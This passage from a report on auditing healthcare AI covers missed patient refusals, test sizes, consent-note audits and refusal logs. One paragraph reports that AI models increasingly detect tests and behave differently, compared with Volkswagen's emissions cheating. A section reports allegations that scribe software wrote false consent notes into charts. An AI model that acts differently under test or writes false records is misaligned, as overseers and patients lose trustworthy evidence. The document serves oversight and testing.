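| **Refusers who complete care** | Refusers who got the care they still wanted, divided by all refusers who wanted it | Counting a promised call-back as care |
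| **Gaps between groups** | Each measure above, separately by language, disability and age | Publishing only the average |

Measured response time can vary greatly depending on when timing starts. The dressing robot described earlier paused milliseconds after the force crossed its limit, but several seconds after the first sign of a snag. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first figure even though a woman trying to free her arm would wait several seconds for the robot to pause.

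Average waiting times can mislead if they leave out patients who hang up. If eight of ten patients who refuse reach a person in two minutes and the other two hang up after 15, the average wait among those who got through is two minutes. It's more honest to report that 80% reached someone within two minutes and 20% hung up before reaching anyone.

A clinic needs to compare how often patients who refuse the AI agent and patients who accept it complete their care. If 90% of callers who accept the agent have their scan within a month but only 70% of refusers do, refusing may be causing some patients to miss or delay their scans. Refusers may also be older or find it harder to travel, which could explain some of the gap. The clinic can check by comparing patients of similar age who need the same scan.

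### Why few patients refuse

Suppose a clinic records that 1% of patients refused the AI scribe. The rate could be low because doctors explain the scribe clearly and nearly everyone is happy to have it. The physician Baum (2026) argues in *Patient perspective on AI scribes* that patients accept the tool when doctors handle the conversation well.

The second clinic relies on a notice in the waiting room that few people read.

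At the third clinic, patients know about the scribe but find it hard to refuse. A patient might tick "no" on the form and then hear from an assistant that most people agree. Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record*, an Australian report on AI scribes, cites an extreme case from The Guardian, in which a Melbourne psychiatrist turns away new patients who don't consent to AI note-taking. Such a practice might record no refusals, because everyone who refused went elsewhere.

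Asking patients can distinguish these clinics even though the refusal rate can't. Someone outside the care team could ask a sample of patients after the visit whether they knew software was recording, whether anyone asked their permission, whether they wanted it off, and what happened if they said so. If 90 of 200 patients didn't know about the scribe, the clinic isn't informing patients well enough. If 30 wanted it off but only two said so, refusing is probably too difficult or too embarrassing.

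Managers can also compare doctors. If one doctor records no refusals in 400 visits while colleagues with similar patients record 5%, about 20 refusals would be expected. That doctor may be unusually good at explaining the scribe, or may not be asking. A third check is to explain the scribe more fully and see whether the refusal rate changes. In the NYU survey the refusal rate more than doubled, so a clinic whose rate stays at 1% after a much fuller explanation has better reason to think its patients are satisfied.

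### Testing with people who refuse on purpose

Medical schools have long used actors as simulated patients to test students, and a developer can test a telephone agent the same way. The developer should give each actor a situation, such as "You want the scan, you don't want to talk to a machine, and you hate being rude," and let her find her own words, as a patient would.

Afterwards, the actor marks the point in the recording where she first meant to refuse. This gives the testers a reliable record of what the caller wanted, which they rarely have with real calls. In a robot test, a volunteer could press a silent handheld button when she decides to refuse, then show her refusal by stiffening, turning away or speaking. The testers would measure how long the robot takes to stop after she presses the button.

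At least as many tests should involve willing people as people who refuse, to catch needless withdrawals. These willing people might complain about machines but continue, pause to look for a pen, or shift in the sling because a strap has twisted.

Testers should include people whose speech or movements the system is likely to misread. Healthy volunteers should test a lifting robot first, staying close to the mattress, and a weighted dummy should replace them in power-failure tests. Some later testers must be people who need lifting, because healthy volunteers can't substitute for frail residents.

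Software can also play the patient, as it did in De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps. It can make thousands of calls overnight, which helps catch obvious faults after an update. But these calls can't replace tests with people, because a language model playing a patient may refuse more clearly than a tired 80-year-old would and, if it resembles the model under test, may share its blind spots.

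Before testing begins, the clinic and the developer should agree on what result would block release. For a lifting robot, one missed "stop" should be enough. If they decide after seeing the results, they will be tempted to excuse failures.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an agent honors all 300 refusals in a test. It may still miss some in service. If its true missed-refusal rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

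p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 tests, p is 0.99%. If the true miss rate were 1% or more, over 95% of 300-test runs would include at least one miss. If a run has no misses, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

A clinic with 40,000 contacts a year and a 4% refusal rate would have 1,600 refusals. If the agent missed 1% of these, it would continue care after 16 refusals. A perfect score in 300 tests is therefore compatible with up to 16 missed refusals a year.

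| Misses in 300 tests | Highest plausible missed-refusal rate | Missed refusals a year, out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Up to 16 |
| 1 | 1.6% | Up to 25 |
| 3 | 2.6% | Up to 41 |
| 5 | 3.5% | Up to 56 |

Whether 16 is acceptable depends on the machine. Sixteen callers who have to hang up and try again lose some time, but a robot lifting 16 people against their will would be a scandal. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, which is feasible for phone calls but slow for lifts. For the robot, it makes more sense to rely on a stop button that engineers can verify separately.

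A large test can still include too few callers from a small group to estimate reliably how often the agent misses their refusals. If 2% of the 300 test callers speak Tamil, the agent has been tested on only six refusals in Tamil. Even if it misses none of them, its true miss rate in Tamil could be as high as 39%. A clinic that wants the same assurance for Tamil speakers needs 300 tests in Tamil.

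Comparing groups takes even more tests. Suppose the agent misses 2 of 100 refusals in English and 8 of 100 in Spanish. If the agent were equally accurate in both languages, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The clinic should treat the result as a warning and run more Spanish tests before drawing a conclusion. Meanwhile, the clinic can tell its Spanish-speaking staff to expect callers whose refusals the agent missed.

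The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose testers use 10 different refusals and repeat each one 30 times. If the agent always responds to the same wording in the same way, the 300 trials count as only 10 independent tests. Even if the agent passed them all, its missed-refusal rate could still be as high as 26%.

At six minutes each, 300 test calls take 30 hours. Most clinics could spare that time, so a supplier that has made only 20 can't really claim that more would take too long.

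### Why a test can overstate how well the system works

Tests that reuse the training scripts show little about how the agent handles refusals worded differently. Suppose the agent recognizes every refusal worded like those in its training but misses 20% of the others. If 30% of real refusals have unfamiliar wording, the agent would miss 0.3 × 20%, or 6%, of all refusals. It would score perfectly on its own scripts and still miss 96 of the clinic's 1,600 refusals.

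The people who write the tests should not have seen the training examples. The tests also need new wording after a repair. If the developer trains the agent on ten failures and then reruns the same test, the agent will probably pass even if it has learned nothing more general.

AI models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. The warning concerns the most capable general-purpose models, so it isn't direct evidence about clinic telephone agents, but many agents run on such models. Even simple software can be made to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then.

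A careless test is easy for the agent to detect, for example if every caller uses the same number, speaks from a quiet room and gives a birth date of January 1, 1950. Testers should use ordinary phones, invent believable patients, and leave the television on in some calls. They can then run a second set of calls with obvious signs of testing. If the agent misses 1% of refusals in the obvious tests and 6% in the disguised ones, the clinic should plan for 6% and ask the developer to explain the difference.

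### Finding missed refusals in real care

Unannounced test calls can continue after release, and they test the clinic as well as the software. The agent may transfer a caller correctly at 12:30 on a Monday when no one is at the desk to answer. Testers can also compare what happens to callers who accept the agent and callers who refuse it, much like the mystery shoppers who phoned primary care offices in English and Spanish.

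Managers should tell staff that test calls happen, but not when. Testers should immediately cancel any appointment they book so that they don't take it from a patient, and they should never report symptoms that could cause an ambulance to be sent.

Twenty-five calls a month add up to 300 a year, but the clinic can combine only the calls made since the last software update. Small monthly batches are still good at catching sudden failures. If an update raised the missed-refusal rate to 10%, a batch of 25 calls would have a 93% chance of including at least one miss. If the rate rose to 5%, the chance would be 72%.

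Reviewing recordings of real calls is a weak way to estimate how often the agent misses refusals. Suppose it misses 5% of the clinic's 1,600 refusals. Those 80 missed refusals are scattered among about 38,500 calls that the system recorded as ordinary. A random sample of 300 of those calls would contain 0.6 missed refusals on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none.

Reviewers will find more missed refusals if they concentrate on suspicious calls, such as those in which a caller repeated herself, fell silent for a long time or hung up early. If 1,000 calls have such signs and include 40 of the 80 missed refusals, a sample of 300 of them should turn up about 12. These recordings are better than test calls for showing the developer what to fix. They don't give the overall rate of missed refusals, because the other 40 are among more than 37,000 calls without such signs,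 so test calls are better for estimating it.

Patients and carers should do some of the listening, because they may recognize an indirect refusal that a developer hears as small talk. Like the people who label training recordings, they should work separately at first and shouldn't see how the agent classified the call. If they disagree, the clinic can ask the caller, provided she has agreed to be contacted.

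An outside observer or a relative could attend some lifts to look for refusals, if the resident is comfortable with that, since a care home can't film residents in the bath for volunteers to review. Staff will probably be more patient while someone is watching, so the home should also look for indirect signs, such as a resident whose transfers take much longer on one aide's shifts.

### The Sharp lawsuit and what a consent note proves

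An auditor checking whether a patient agreed to an AI scribe would normally start with the medical record. Jose Saucedo's lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare challenges that record. He filed it on November 26, 2025, according to *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

Saucedo alleges that a Sharp clinic used the Abridge app to record his appointment in July 2025 without telling him. He also alleges, de Marco reports, that Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". Saucedo says that when he contacted the clinic, it apologized, acknowledged the recording and told him that the file might remain on the vendor's servers for about a month. He estimates in the suit that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

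Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation and that Abridge did not respond. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that the case was still open after patients sued two more California health systems in April 2026. All of this remains allegation, since there seems to be no published ruling on whether the notes were false.

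Others have made similar claims about Abridge. Christina Washington and two other patients challenge its use by Sutter Health and MemorialCare in their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). A parent suing Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio says that nobody mentioned the recording. The hospital "strongly" disputes this (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). A Pennsylvania suit relies on the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, 2026). Several lawsuits make it more likely that the problem is real somewhere, but lawyers also borrow from one another's complaints, and the number of suits doesn't show how many consent notes are wrong.

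Abridge sensibly suggests that clinicians explain the recording and then ask, "Is that okay with you?" But a health system can't assume that its clinicians follow this advice. KFF Health News reports that clinicians commonly accept spoken consent, so there may be no signature to check. If the software adds a consent statement whenever someone starts a recording, the statement doesn't prove that the patient agreed.

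A health system can check its notes against what people said:

1. **Draw a random sample** of notes that state that the patient consented.
2. **Listen to the start of each recording.** Two reviewers who haven't seen the note decide separately whether the clinician asked and the patient agreed, the clinician only announced the recording, the patient refused, or nobody mentioned it.
3. **Compare their answers with the notes.**
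4. **Ask the patient and the clinician** about every mismatch.
5. **Find out who or what wrote the statement,** and correct any that are false.

If reviewers sample 200 consent notes and hear a clear yes in 170 of the recordings, only an announcement in 20 and nothing in 10, the recordings fail to support 30 of the notes, or 15%. The fourth step matters because those 30 notes may still be true. A medical assistant may have asked for consent in the corridor before the recording began.

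A recording can prove that the patient agreed only if it includes the conversation about consent, but starting it before she answers would mean recording her without permission. The clinician can ask with the app off, start it only after she says yes, and then say, "You've agreed that I can record this. Is that still right?" If she hesitates, the clinician stops recording and deletes the audio.

A separate record of consent would also help. The newsletter AI Health Pulse argues that the system that asks for consent should be independent of the one the patient is consenting to. This is sound advice even if Sharp wins its case. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it gets written consent every year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. An auditor there could at least compare the two records, although an annual signature doesn't show what the patient said at a particular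 visit.

Patients may be unable to make this comparison themselves. In 2026, a Washington State judge ruled that patients have no right to the audio, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The judge treated the audio as administrative material, similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. The association had supported the physicians in the case. Courts in other states may disagree, but for now a patient who disputes a consent note may depend on the health system to check it. A fair service would let her hear the beginning of the recording before deleting the file.

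### What the log must hold

For every session, including those in which the software detected no refusal, the log should hold:

- the date, the task, the language, and the exact version of the software;
- what the patient heard or read about the machine, what she answered, and who recorded the answer;
- any sign of refusal, in her own words where possible, and who or what noticed it;
- the times when the sign began, when the machine reacted, and when the patient was safe;
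- where the machine stopped, such as on the bed or on the chair;
- who took over, when they spoke to her, and whether she got the care she wanted;
- any later offer of the machine, with the reason for it;
- every change to the entry, with the name of the person who made it.

A log that holds only the refusals the software detected will always show a missed-refusal rate of zero. The scribe's draft note is also a poor place to record a refusal, because a summary might leave out an aside like that. AI Health Pulse cites a study that found omissions in 3.45% of the sentences it examined in AI-written clinical notes.

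Some patients refuse because they don't want to be recorded, so a service can't record them to prove that it respected their wishes. If it uses an AI scribe, it can log when the microphone was on without keeping any sound. Without listening to the audio, an auditor can then compare the list of patients who refused with the list of audio files on the vendor's servers. A file for a patient who refused means the service missed her refusal, unless she had first agreed and the recording stopped when she changed her mind.

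This method works less well for a telephone agent. Without audio, nobody can check afterwards whether a caller asked for a person three times. If the clinic reviews only recorded calls, it also misses the callers who haven't agreed to be recorded, who are the most likely to object to the agent. It can partly fill this gap by using test callers who have agreed to be recorded but behave like patients who haven't, and by asking real patients about their calls.

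Auditors want to keep recordings for longer than patients who object to them would like. If a vendor deletes audio after a month, an annual audit will have almost no recordings to review. The clinic can instead draw its sample every week, review it before the deletion date and keep only the result. When it asks for consent, it should tell patients that two people may listen to a recording before it is deleted, because saying only "we delete the recording" could mislead them.

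### Who audits now

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that organizations tell patients about AI where appropriate, monitor the quality of their tools and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and none of its seven main elements covers whether staff and machines comply with refusals. A hospital could still apply it to refusals by reporting each missed one as a safety event.

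Stanford Health Care has gone further in involving patients. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describes 10 paid volunteers with varied health conditions and backgrounds, who joined in fall 2024 and were trained in AI basics. Before each assessment, an ethics team explains a tool to them in plain English, including what the team knows about its performance. Four of them then discuss the tool on a video call, thinking aloud about what could go wrong. All panel members can suggest changes to the team's draft report. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports 14 members and monthly meetings, so the panel has probably grown.

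Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, conclude from this experience that involving patients is feasible and valuable, and that most American health organizations largely exclude them. STAT News discussed their article in May in *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* (2026). Mello adds that the panel has not delayed assessments and that patients with long experience of the hospital can point out problems in its routines. Mello, Nag and their colleagues run the program or serve on it, so this isn't an independent evaluation.

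The panel assesses proposed uses of AI and doesn't check what happened to individual patients who refused. Its method would also work for reviewing refusals, since members could listen to test calls and discuss what the caller wanted. But Stanford recruited the members from patients who already volunteer at the hospital, who are probably more trusting than average. A panel that reviews refusals should include several people who have refused.

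Utah's prescription pilots have the most detailed official checks, but these mainly assess whether the AI made the right medical decision. Doctronic plans to count requests for a physician's review, but the count will miss any patient who asked in words the software didn't recognize. To detect these missed requests, the state would need to review a sample of conversations or send in test patients. It could add both to the next agreement it signs.
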